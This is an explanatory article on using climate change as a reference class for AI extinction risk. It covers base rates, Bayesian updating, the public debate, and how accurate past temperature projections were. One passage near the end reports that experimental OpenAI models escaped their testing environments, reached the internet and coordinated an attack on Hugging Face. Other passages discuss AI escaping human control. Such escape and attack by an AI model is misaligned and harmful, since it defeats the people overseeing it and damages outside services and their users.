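# Climate change as a reference class for judging long-range technological risks

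## What does it mean to treat climate change as a reference class?

Climate change is the warming of the Earth and the accompanying shift in weather, caused mainly by people burning coal, oil and gas. Scientists warned of it decades before most people could have noticed it, and the public spent much of the time since arguing over whether to believe them. Some researchers now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people could escape human control and do damage on the scale of human extinction, while others find the idea far-fetched. There is no precedent to consult, so both camps draw comparisons, often with climate change. Those who are worried about AI recall experts who raised an alarm, met disbelief and turned out right, while the skeptics recall alarm that went well beyond the facts.

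Both use climate change as a *reference class*, or as a member of one. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes help predict it. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way, such as the share of building projects that finished late. A forecaster who starts from the base rate, before studying the case at hand, takes the *outside view*, while one who reasons only from the details of the case takes the *inside view*.

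### Estimating a project from similar projects

These ideas come from the psychology of planning. A builder who wants to know when a house will be ready usually lists the stages of the work and adds up the weeks. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why this total is too low. The house is finished on time only if there are no mishaps, such as late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent mishaps at 5% each, it is about 40%. They advised asking how long such projects usually take, because those times already include delays that nobody foresaw.

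Kahneman had learned this from his own mistake. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook in Israel, and as he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the members guessed that they would need about two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet the expert's own guess, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it. Kahneman adds that the close match with the other teams' record was surely a fluke and proves nothing about the method. Likewise, a single warning that came true doesn't prove that the method behind it works.

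Planners have since turned the idea into a routine procedure. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes its use on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% to allow for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £319 million. Reviewers compared this with the overruns on 46 similar rail projects and put the likelier cost at £357 million, with a 50% risk of exceeding even that. To cut the risk to 20%, the city would have had to set aside £400 million.

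The method is appealing partly because it works whatever the source of the error. In *Delusions of Success* (2003), Dan Lovallo and Kahneman blamed bad forecasts mostly on honest optimism. Flyvbjerg (2003) replied that they had underrated deliberate "cooking" of the numbers to get ventures started. A record of actual outcomes corrects for both. Similarly, a good record of past warnings would be useful whether the people who issued them were sincere or exaggerating for effect.

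The outside view does not require anyone to throw the details away. Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for combining the two:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the outcomes, from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of its type sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If ρ were 0, the best guess would be 4,000 for every novel of that type.

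Kahneman and Tversky themselves raised the obvious objection to such a method, which is that it will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond anything yet seen. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, and that in most situations this is not worthwhile. That seems right for book sales but is much less clear for catastrophes, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who strongly advocate the outside view, also concede that it may fail for unprecedented outcomes.

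### One case belongs to many classes

Every case belongs to more than one class, and the classes often have different base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt a modern statement of it from Hájek (2007), *The reference class problem is your problem too*. They illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Judged as an attendee, Alfred has a 99% chance of having sneaked in. Judged as a former Boy Scout, he has a 10% chance, because nine of the ten scouts at the rodeo paid. Judged as a Canadian, he has a 33% chance, because two of the three Canadians paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there, so no data exist for the class that fits him best.

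Choosing a reference class is also a problem in construction, though a milder one. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail projects and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and a railway tunnel could be assigned to either class. The usual advice is to choose a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. These aims conflict, and Flyvbjerg notes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, which have few precedents.

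A warning about AI could fit several reference classes. It could count as an environmental alarm, since it predicts worldwide harm as a by-product of economic growth, and some well-known alarms of that kind proved wrong. It could also count as a forecast backed by a scientific consensus, a class that presumably has a better record, though whether AI researchers agree enough for this is disputed. It also fits among fears of new technology, alongside old worries about machines that people now use routinely. Climate change belongs to both of the first two classes, which helps explain why people can cite it for opposite conclusions.

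Kahneman advised trying several reference classes, in a 2023 interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). If their statistics agree, the estimate is probably about right; if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". This is sensible, but base rates alone cannot settle the matter when the classes disagree. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of one person comparing the internet to the invention of agriculture and another comparing it to television. Both claim the outside view, and the entry suggests that such arguments tend to end with each person insisting on their own reference class.

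In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the term had lost its meaning. People around him used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, plain intuition about what is likely, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted methods with little evidence behind them because those methods shared a name with one that has a lot. He proposed that people drop the term and say which method they mean, and he reserved *analogy* for comparisons that rest on few cases or loose similarities.

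One reviewer of the post thought it much too absolute, and said that misuse of a word is a poor reason to give it up. Another reader found a real pattern in the term's many uses, with "outside" arguments relying on how things generally go and "inside" arguments relying on mechanisms. But even on this reading, calling something the outside view doesn't show how strong it is as evidence. By Kokotajlo's standard, "AI is like climate change" is an analogy until somebody says which cases are in the class and how each turned out.

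### What climate change can contribute

"Climate change" can stand for three different things in such an argument, and they carry very different weight.

One is the body of numerical, dated forecasts that climate scientists have published, which anyone can check against thermometer readings. The forecasts of global temperature have done well. This is a reference class in the full sense, with many members and known outcomes. Having many cases also helps when models conflict. Roth and Tolbert show that when two models make predictions about many cases and often disagree, the cases on which they disagree can be used to prove at least one of them wrong. There is no such test for a lone case like Alfred's. Still, the climate forecasts are not fully independent, since they concern one planet and share much of their physics. They are also forecasts of a physical quantity, so they are primarily a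 reference class for other forecasts of physical quantities.

Climate change can also be treated as a single warning that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet and do serious harm. The planet has warmed and some of the harm has occurred, but much of the rest is still in the future. The warning counts as one case, however many papers scientists wrote about it, because there was one industrial revolution on one Earth and thousands of forecasts would have failed together if the basic theory had been wrong. The case also wasn't chosen at random. People bring it up because they already know, or think they know, how it turned out.

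Nobody has seen extreme warming cause a worst-case outcome such as the collapse of civilisation, but there hasn't been enough warming yet to rule it out. It is also a single case whose outcome is unknown, so it can't count as either a hit or a miss in a base rate. Yet people often count it. Some say that climate doom never arrived, so AI doom won't either, which treats an open case as a failed prediction. Others say that climate scientists were right, so warnings of extinction by AI deserve the same trust, but that trust was earned by temperature forecasts, which are a different kind of claim. Kahneman and Tversky noted that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes, because those outcomes are still in the distant future. This is true of the worst outcomes of both climate change and AI.

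### Forecasts and projections

Even when the outcome is known, judging whether a climate prediction came true takes some care. An unconditional forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that the world will be half a degree warmer in 2040. A *projection* is a claim about what will happen if some assumption holds, usually one about emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, makes the same distinction. Its definition, which the European Commission's research centre reproduces in *Climate projection*, describes projections as resting on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized".

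So a projection can miss because the model is wrong about the climate or, separately, because its users are wrong about future emissions. Suppose a model projected one degree of warming on the assumption that emissions would double, and the world warmed by half a degree. If emissions did double, the model was wrong about the climate. If they stayed flat, the model may have been right about the climate while its users were wrong about the economy. Researchers can find out by running the model with the actual emissions and comparing the result with the observed warming.

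Critics suspect that calling a forecast a projection is an excuse. Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, written at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a bad forecast reveals a flawed model, and that renaming the forecast a projection changes nothing. The objection has force when nobody checks the projection against actual emissions, but much less once somebody does. Briggs could also point to confusion about the terms among scientists, which newspaper readers surely share. The IPCC reserves "prediction" for probable developments and "projection" for possible ones, but when Bray and von Storch (2009), in *“Prediction” or “Projection”?*, surveyed climate scientists, about 29% connected projections with probable developments and about 20% connected predictions with merely possible ones.

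Many warnings about AI are also projections, of the form "if companies build such systems without better safeguards, disaster is likely". If the companies adopt the safeguards and no disaster follows, that outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right.

### From a base rate to a probability

A base rate is where an estimate starts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far to move from there. Its simplest form uses odds:

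posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Two people who agree about the evidence for a new warning of disaster can still assign it very different probabilities if they compare it to different sets of past warnings. In an invented example, the first person chooses a class of 20 past warnings, one of which came true, so the prior odds on the new warning are 1 to 19. The new warning rests on a mechanism that scientists have measured in the laboratory, as do 60% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, the posterior odds are 6 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to 24%. If the second person chooses a class in which half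 the warnings came true, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the same evidence makes them 6 to 1, and the probability is 86%.

A single case can change the result of this calculation considerably. If the first person adds climate change to the list as a warning that came true, the prior odds double to 2 to 19, and the final probability rises from 24% to 39%. If they add it as a false alarm, the final probability falls to 23%. A base rate that depends this much on how someone scores one disputed case is unreliable, and most lists of past warnings are short enough to have this problem.

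The likelihood ratio is no more reliable. The 60% and the 10% are also base rates, so someone would have to calculate them by counting cases in some class of warnings. Where no count exists, they are judgements. There is also a risk of counting the same fact twice. Someone who puts the AI warning in the class of "forecasts backed by a scientific consensus" has already taken the consensus into account, and cannot then multiply the odds again because the experts agree.

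## What do people conclude about AI when they compare it with climate change?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), found it odd that this caused such a stir, since others had been saying much the same for years. Many people who joined the argument compared AI with climate change.

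In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the blogger nescio13 (2026) remarked that the scientifically literate people who fear global warming and those who fear AI form two almost completely separate groups, which hardly interact. Those who do compare the two risks have drawn at least five conclusions. Some say that the world ignored climate scientists and should not make the same mistake with AI researchers. Others say that both alarms are false, that fear of AI distracts from the real emergency of climate change, or that AI is the deadlier threat. A few say that governments exaggerate the danger from the climate and play down the danger from AI.

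Some of these arguments work only if climate forecasts were accurate. Others rely only on the politics of AI and climate change being alike, so the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't affect them.

### Listening to the experts this time

Toggweiler (2026) wrote in *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen* ("We must not repeat with AI the mistakes we made on climate change"), on the Swiss news site watson, that researchers have been warning about the climate for 75 years, while people have stood in their own way. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) argued that since the 1970s the world has worried about inflation and geopolitics when it should have been worrying about the climate, and that in 2025 it was arguably neglecting AI in the same way.

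Some people argue that climate scientists warned of serious harm and were right, and that governments made the harm worse by responding slowly. They say AI researchers are now giving a comparable warning, which governments should heed sooner. This argument depends on the warnings being accurate, because ignoring a false alarm does little harm. It depends just as much on the warnings being comparable, and the success of temperature forecasts doesn't automatically make other researchers, using other methods, trustworthy. Without a separate reason to trust the AI warning, the climate case shows only that societies can ignore experts who are right. That is still a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger can't be real because governments would have acted by now.

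In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman used the comparison for advice rather than as evidence. He listed several parallels. The many harms of climate change all come through greenhouse gases, and those of AI through its growing capability. Each problem has many contributors, so governments will probably need international agreements. The first solutions people thought of, slashing energy use or halting AI development, were very burdensome, but better technology may make them less so. Newman also expects AI policy to be a patchwork, as climate policy has been, because neat solutions such as a carbon price have proved hard to enact.

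Newman concluded from this that people worried about AI should "play the long game". In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they did when he wrote, and the oil and car companies firmly opposed serious action. Decades of work by scientists, entrepreneurs and campaigners made solar power cheaper than coal. When American politicians were ready to pass a large climate law, organisations that had spent years on the details were there to help write it. Newman wants AI safety advocates to start building such organisations now, before they know exactly which policies they will need.

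None of this requires accurate temperature forecasts. The history of solar panels and climate treaties would still be a useful guide to changing an industry if the models had overestimated the warming by half. But the advice depends on AI being dangerous, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that. It also depends on there being enough time. Newman thought the really serious risks would come "in the middle and long run", but a strategy that took climate campaigners several decades is of little use to someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years.

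A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), draws lessons mostly from the movement's mistakes. It says campaigners led people to see the 1.5°C warming target as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. They also treated adaptation as surrender, wrote off China too early, and relied on facts and fear when people cared more about their daily lives. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were worried about job losses and only 27% about AI systems going rogue.

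The lesson about cliff edges is the hardest to apply to AI. The campaigner doubts that there is a clear point at which AI suddenly becomes dangerous, and that seems right for spam, fraud or unemployment. Newman agreed but made "one big exception" for the point at which an AI system could escape human control. That may be a real threshold, though nobody knows where it lies, and it matters most for claims of extinction.

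### How similar are the two risks?

How far a lesson from climate change applies to AI depends on which features the two problems share. The table compares them, drawing largely on Newman and the campaigner's essay.

| Feature | Climate change | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Greenhouse gases from billions of emitters | Increasingly capable AI systems, with a handful of companies in the lead |
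| Who bears the harm | Everyone to some degree, but some populations far more than others | In the worst case everyone, including the builders |
| Cost of prevention | Many trillions of dollars, much of which would otherwise go on fossil fuels | Little money by comparison, but large lost benefits if development slows |
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Probably faster, possibly sudden |
| Reversibility | Partly irreversible, though extinction looks very unlikely | Extinction would be permanent, and loss of control might be |
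| Early harm | Heatwaves, floods and fires, with deaths and losses that researchers can count | Deepfakes, lost jobs and security incidents, all far short of catastrophe |
| Expert agreement | Broad consensus that people are causing the warming | No comparable consensus about catastrophe |
| Industry's stance | Few in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem for much of its history | Many insiders warn about it in public |

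The most important differences between the two risks are probably speed and reversibility. Slow action on climate change has caused harm, but governments can still learn from the damage and do more. If an AI system suddenly took control, they might not get a second chance. Slow warming also gave climate scientists decades to check their forecasts against measurements, and AI researchers may not have that time. A fast, irreversible risk would therefore make a correct warning about AI more urgent but also harder to verify.

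Coal and oil powered two centuries of rising living standards, and people have been reluctant to give them up for that reason. The campaigner therefore overstates the contrast when arguing that restraint is harder to defend for AI, since "nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer". The campaigner is right that AI should be easier to regulate because it has only a few leading companies. But Newman points out that clean energy can now be cheaper than dirty energy, whereas safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI. Companies that don't care about the climate may still buy solar panels to save money, but price would give them no reason to choose the safer AI system.

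People also interpret the AI industry's stance in opposite ways. Newman counts it as an advantage that many AI researchers admit the danger, which oil companies for a long time did not. The climate futurist Alex Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, sees strong parallels between the two crises, but not in how the industries talk about the danger. He suspects that some people in AI dwell on worst cases because this makes their expertise or their companies look more valuable, and he asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil was going to melt the ice caps. A warning is more credible when the person giving it gives something up to do so, so someone who leaves a well-paid job to speak out is more credible than a chief executive whose warning also promotes the company.

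### Two false alarms

On 14 September 2026, US president Donald Trump published six social media posts dismissing fears about AI. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam", according to the AFP report *I am the hoax buster* (2026) in RTL Today. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) noted in the Axios article *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had grouped AI fears with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Trump has also called the Epstein files and the rising cost of living hoaxes.

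The list of things Trump calls hoaxes is useless as a reference class. He had to judge each one false before adding it, so the list can't be evidence that the next one is false too.

The comparison with global warming alone is a proper argument, but it falsely assumes that the climate warning was wrong. The planet has warmed much as scientists said it would. Of the five conclusions, this is the only one that the temperature record directly undermines. The record removes a precedent for dismissing the AI warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is true. A skeptic could make a better argument by accepting the warming and pointing instead to particular predictions of climate disaster that failed.

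Much of the talk of a hoax is about motives. Trump's adviser David Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026), a guest post on the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That?, blames philanthropists who fund a push for global governance of AI. Money and politics may help explain why an idea spreads, but donors fund true ideas as well as false ones. Trump asked, as an accusation, why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". One possible answer is that some of their leaders believe their own warnings.

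### A distraction from the real emergency

Another group of critics accepts climate science but rejects the talk of AI doom. Ball argues that the story of AI destroying humanity comes from the AI industry. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and that journalists have let these companies set the terms of the debate. He wants critics to challenge this framing rather than argue about probabilities.

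In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, the writer Margi Prideaux (2026) describes a community gathering, soon after deadly floods in Nepal, where her neighbours huddled around a phone showing a meme about a 10% chance of extinction by AI. She argues that climate change, unlike AI catastrophe, already has an enormous record of measured harm. She cites economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars and 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of the ways warming kills.

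Prideaux also accuses people of misreporting the evidence on AI. She describes a 2025 survey in which 272 experts gave many kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic outcome" within about five years. The researchers defined this as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, none of which is extinction. Climate change already meets the financial standard. She finds it galling that people accept this threshold so easily for AI after demanding ever higher standards of proof from climate scientists.

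Her correction of the survey is useful, but it doesn't refute the 10% figure, since Hubinger gave a similar number for extinction itself. Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable". These are personal judgements, which a reader may give little weight, but they don't come from misreading a survey. The double standard also doesn't show which standard was wrong, since people could demand more proof about AI or could have demanded less about the climate.

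Measured harm is a poor test of a warning about the future. Climate scientists in the 1970s had almost no measured damage to show, so by this test the public would have been right to dismiss them. An argument that relies on the success of climate science therefore should not use this test.

The word "distraction" also implies that attention to AI comes at the expense of the climate. That can happen when the two compete for a newspaper's front page, but some prominent climate writers have taken up both causes. McKibben (2026), in *A human environmentalism*, calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced, but thinks that a realistic chance of AI killing billions would be reason enough to "pull the plug". The climate journalist Andy Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, likewise told his readers that both problems matter.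 McKibben and Prideaux also both object to the electricity that data centres consume, which is a physical link between the two problems and doesn't depend on any analogy.

### The deadlier risk

Hinton compared the two risks in May 2023, soon after leaving Google so that he could speak freely. In *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, Daniel (2023) reported in Fortune that Hinton did not want to "devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk, but thought that AI "might end up being more urgent". Part of his reason was that climate change has an obvious remedy, which is to stop burning carbon, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Not knowing the remedy is a reason to start work early, but it isn't evidence that the danger is greater. Knowing the remedy has not been enough to solve climate change either. Hinton also thought that even a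 pause in AI development was "utterly unrealistic", because China would not join one.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, which broadly means AI systems that pursue goals other than those people intend. He meant these as rough personal estimates, each of which could "easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

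The ranking would hold even with errors of that size. If Ord's estimate was three times too high for AI and three times too low for climate change, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. If both errors ran the other way, it would be 900 times as dangerous. But in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) found a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for such a subject and thought that uncertainty of orders of magnitude might be appropriate. If the AI estimate was ten times too high and the climate estimate ten times too low, the two risks would be equal, at 1 in 100. MichaelA also couldn't tell whether the AI figure covered only systems that seize power on their own or also included accidents and deliberate misuse.

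The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reaches a similar view of the climate. Its profile *Climate change*, by Benjamin Hilton, considers climate change hundreds of times less likely to cause human extinction directly than risks such as catastrophic pandemics. Hilton put the direct risk at about 1 in 10,000, partly because extinction scenarios require many unlikely events to happen together. He accepts that climate change could also worsen other dangers, such as war between great powers, and guesses that this indirect risk is at most ten times larger. That estimate has little support. How warming might lead to war has almost nothing to do with how it might kill everyone by heat or hunger, so a small direct risk is no evidence of a small indirect one.

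These numbers cover only existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia. A climate disaster that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered, so the numbers don't rank the problems by how much harm each will do.

The low climate estimates depend on climate science, though less on its forecasts for any given decade than on its ability to rule out extremes. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord said he had since lowered his estimate of existential risk from climate change for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered, and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He noted that efforts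 to cut emissions had lowered the risk, whereas the research on sensitivity had shown that it was lower all along. If the worst never happens, the warning will have been useful insofar as people acted on it and exaggerated insofar as the climate was less sensitive than feared. When readers of the forum version raised less encouraging evidence, someone who appears to be Ord conceded that "mixed" might be a better summary.

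No one can yet narrow the range for AI in this way. Ord thought the growing race between companies made AI more dangerous, but he was somewhat reassured that language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals. That is less reassuring after 2026, when OpenAI said, according to AFP, that experimental models had broken out of their testing environments, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that stores code. Ord's estimate for AI is therefore a hundred times his estimate for climate change both because he thinks AI is more dangerous and because scientists understand the climate well enough to rule out many of the worst possibilities. Better understanding of AI could lower or raise the estimate for AI.

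In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) object to the question such rankings try to answer. They complain that their colleagues in existential risk research ask whether climate change is an existential risk, answer no, and conclude that it isn't an important topic for the field. They reply that risk is a matter of likelihood rather than yes or no, that climate change is a set of many impacts that interact with other threats, and that "existential risk" is too vague a term to settle the matter. Three degrees of warming might be manageable in a cooperative and fairly equal world, but catastrophic in one with distrust, war and mass-produced autonomous weapons. They would rather ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk of extinction or of the collapse of industrial society.

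Their point about interaction applies to Ord, because his table lists the risks separately and a war that began over food and ended with AI weapons would belong in several rows. Their point about likelihood doesn't apply to him, since he gave probabilities. Interactions matter for AI too, because how dangerous a given system is depends partly on whether the governments around it are at peace and able to cooperate.

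### Do governments exaggerate one risk and dismiss the other?

*Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a December guest essay on the same climate-skeptic blog, Watts Up With That?, offered a political explanation for how governments treat the two risks. Its author claims that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". The blog campaigns against climate policy, so the essay is evidence of what its author thinks, not of what governments do. The argument is still a curious one for this blog, because it treats scientific assessments as the proper standard for both risks. It also fits poorly with the blog's October post, which described the AI scare as the work of a charity movement "gone crazy". The US government under Trump is an obvious exception to the pattern, as he has dismissed both risks.

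This argument works only if the assessments are about right, and Beard and Kemp think the climate assessments understate the risk. They cite studies that searched the text of IPCC reports and found that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its likelihood and impact deserve, a gap that seems to have grown over time. If they are right, governments that sound more alarmed than the IPCC might be closer to the truth about the worst cases.

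Beard and Kemp give several reasons why research has neglected extreme climate risks. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C and drew research towards them, and hotter worlds are harder to study because they are further from anything people have observed. Fossil fuel companies spent years sowing doubt, which gave scientists an incentive to "err on the side of least drama". Some scientists also feared that talk of extremes would paralyse the public. The IPCC works by consensus, and Beard and Kemp think this tends to produce a lowest common denominator, the opposite of what the study of extreme risks needs. Poor work fills the gap, from speculative doom-mongering to oversimplified economic models.

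This is a useful warning for anyone who wants an IPCC for AI. It also means that a cautious official report on AI would be weak evidence that the worst outcomes are unlikely. But the bias may not be in the same direction. Oil companies accused climate scientists of exaggerating, whereas some AI companies, if Steffen and Ball are right, gain from dramatic claims. An assessment of AI risk could face pressure both from companies that want to avoid regulation and from companies that want their products to seem powerful.

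Beard and Kemp's other lesson is about "response risk", their term for the chance that a response does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. Their climate example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would probably lower the risk in an average future, but if a nuclear war or another disaster stopped the spraying for long, temperatures could rise rapidly. They also worry that governments will use fear of a global catastrophe to justify emergency powers or mass surveillance.

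Some proposals for reducing AI risk carry risks of their own. In Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. Newman accepted the logic but considered it a terrible way to persuade people. Beard and Kemp's approach would first require estimating how much the threat of force raises the chance of a nuclear war and how much it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Climate policy offers little help with that estimate because no country has threatened to bomb another's coal plants to stop global warming.

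## How accurate were past forecasts of global temperature?

Several arguments about AI depend on whether climate scientists were right about warming. Their forecasts of global temperature, published over more than fifty years, can be checked against measurements.

### The earliest forecasts

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C, above the IPCC's present likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. He mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, and he thought industry would take many centuries to change the climate noticeably. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, estimated that a doubling would cause about 2°C of warming and argued that warming had already begun. But he expected well under half a degree by the twenty-first century, and the world is now 1.4 to 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth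 century. His estimate for a doubling was a little low, but his forecast failed mostly because he assumed that people would keep burning fuel at roughly the rate of the 1930s.

The forecasts of the 1970s are easier to assess because they concerned dates only a few decades away. In 1972 John Sawyer of the UK Met Office forecast 0.6°C of warming by 2000, and the world warmed by about half a degree. In 1975 Wallace Broecker, an American geochemist, forecast about 0.8°C of warming over the twentieth century, close to what happened. Both men assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring 2.4°C of warming, according to Skeptical Science's *How well have climate models projected global warming?* Broecker expected carbon dioxide to reach 373 parts per million in 2000, and the measured level was 370, but his forecast for 2016 was 20 parts per million too high. He ignored methane and the other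 greenhouse gases, but this made little difference to his temperature forecast because the cooling effect of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, happened to cancel most of the warming from those gases.

Forecasting warming in the early 1970s was bolder than it sounds now. Scientists thought the world had been cooling for the previous few decades, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have forecast no warming. Still, people remember Sawyer and Broecker partly because they were right, and a fair test also has to include forgotten forecasters.

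### Scoring seventeen projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave a series of future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, the last published in 2001. They scored each of the 17 projections from its publication to 2017, or to the end of the model run if that came sooner. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years is too short to separate warming from natural variation.

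The first test compares the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these rates included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little, so the forecasters had no strong tendency to exaggerate.

A projection can pass because it was accurate or because the test was weak, since natural variation can hide quite large errors over a short period. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a rival who forecasts no change at all. In simplified form:

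skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of "no change")

Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade. A projection of 0.25°C is off by 0.05°C and a forecast of no change is off by 0.20°C, so the projection's skill score is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. A projection of 0.15°C would also score 0.75. One of 0.40°C would score zero, and anything higher would be worse than forecasting no change. The projections' average score was 0.69, so their typical error was a little under a third of the warming that occurred.

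A forecast of no change is an easy baseline to beat in a warming world. It was a natural guess in 1972, but by 1995 a better baseline would have been a straight line through the previous 25 years of temperatures. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, puts the warming from 1970 to 2012 at a fairly steady 0.18°C per decade, so a forecaster could have done well for most of that time by extending the recent trend, without using any physics. The projections from the early 1970s are therefore more impressive than the later ones, although they came from far cruder models.

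### Separating the climate from the emissions

The second test separates errors about the climate from errors about emissions. It uses *forcing*, which is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by something such as added carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Doubling the carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m². Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the rise in forcing from human activity, then scaled the result to a doubling:

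implied transient climate response = 3.7 W/m² × temperature change ÷ forcing change

The *transient climate response* is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise, before the oceans have finished warming. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m² of forcing, so if the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 W/m², the implied response is 3.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 1.85°C. Modellers who assumed too much forcing, and so projected too much warming, can still get the ratio of warming to forcing right.

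Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test. The table gives the skill scores for some of them on both tests.

| Projection | Years scored | Skill: warming over time | Skill: warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
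| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average of all projections | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

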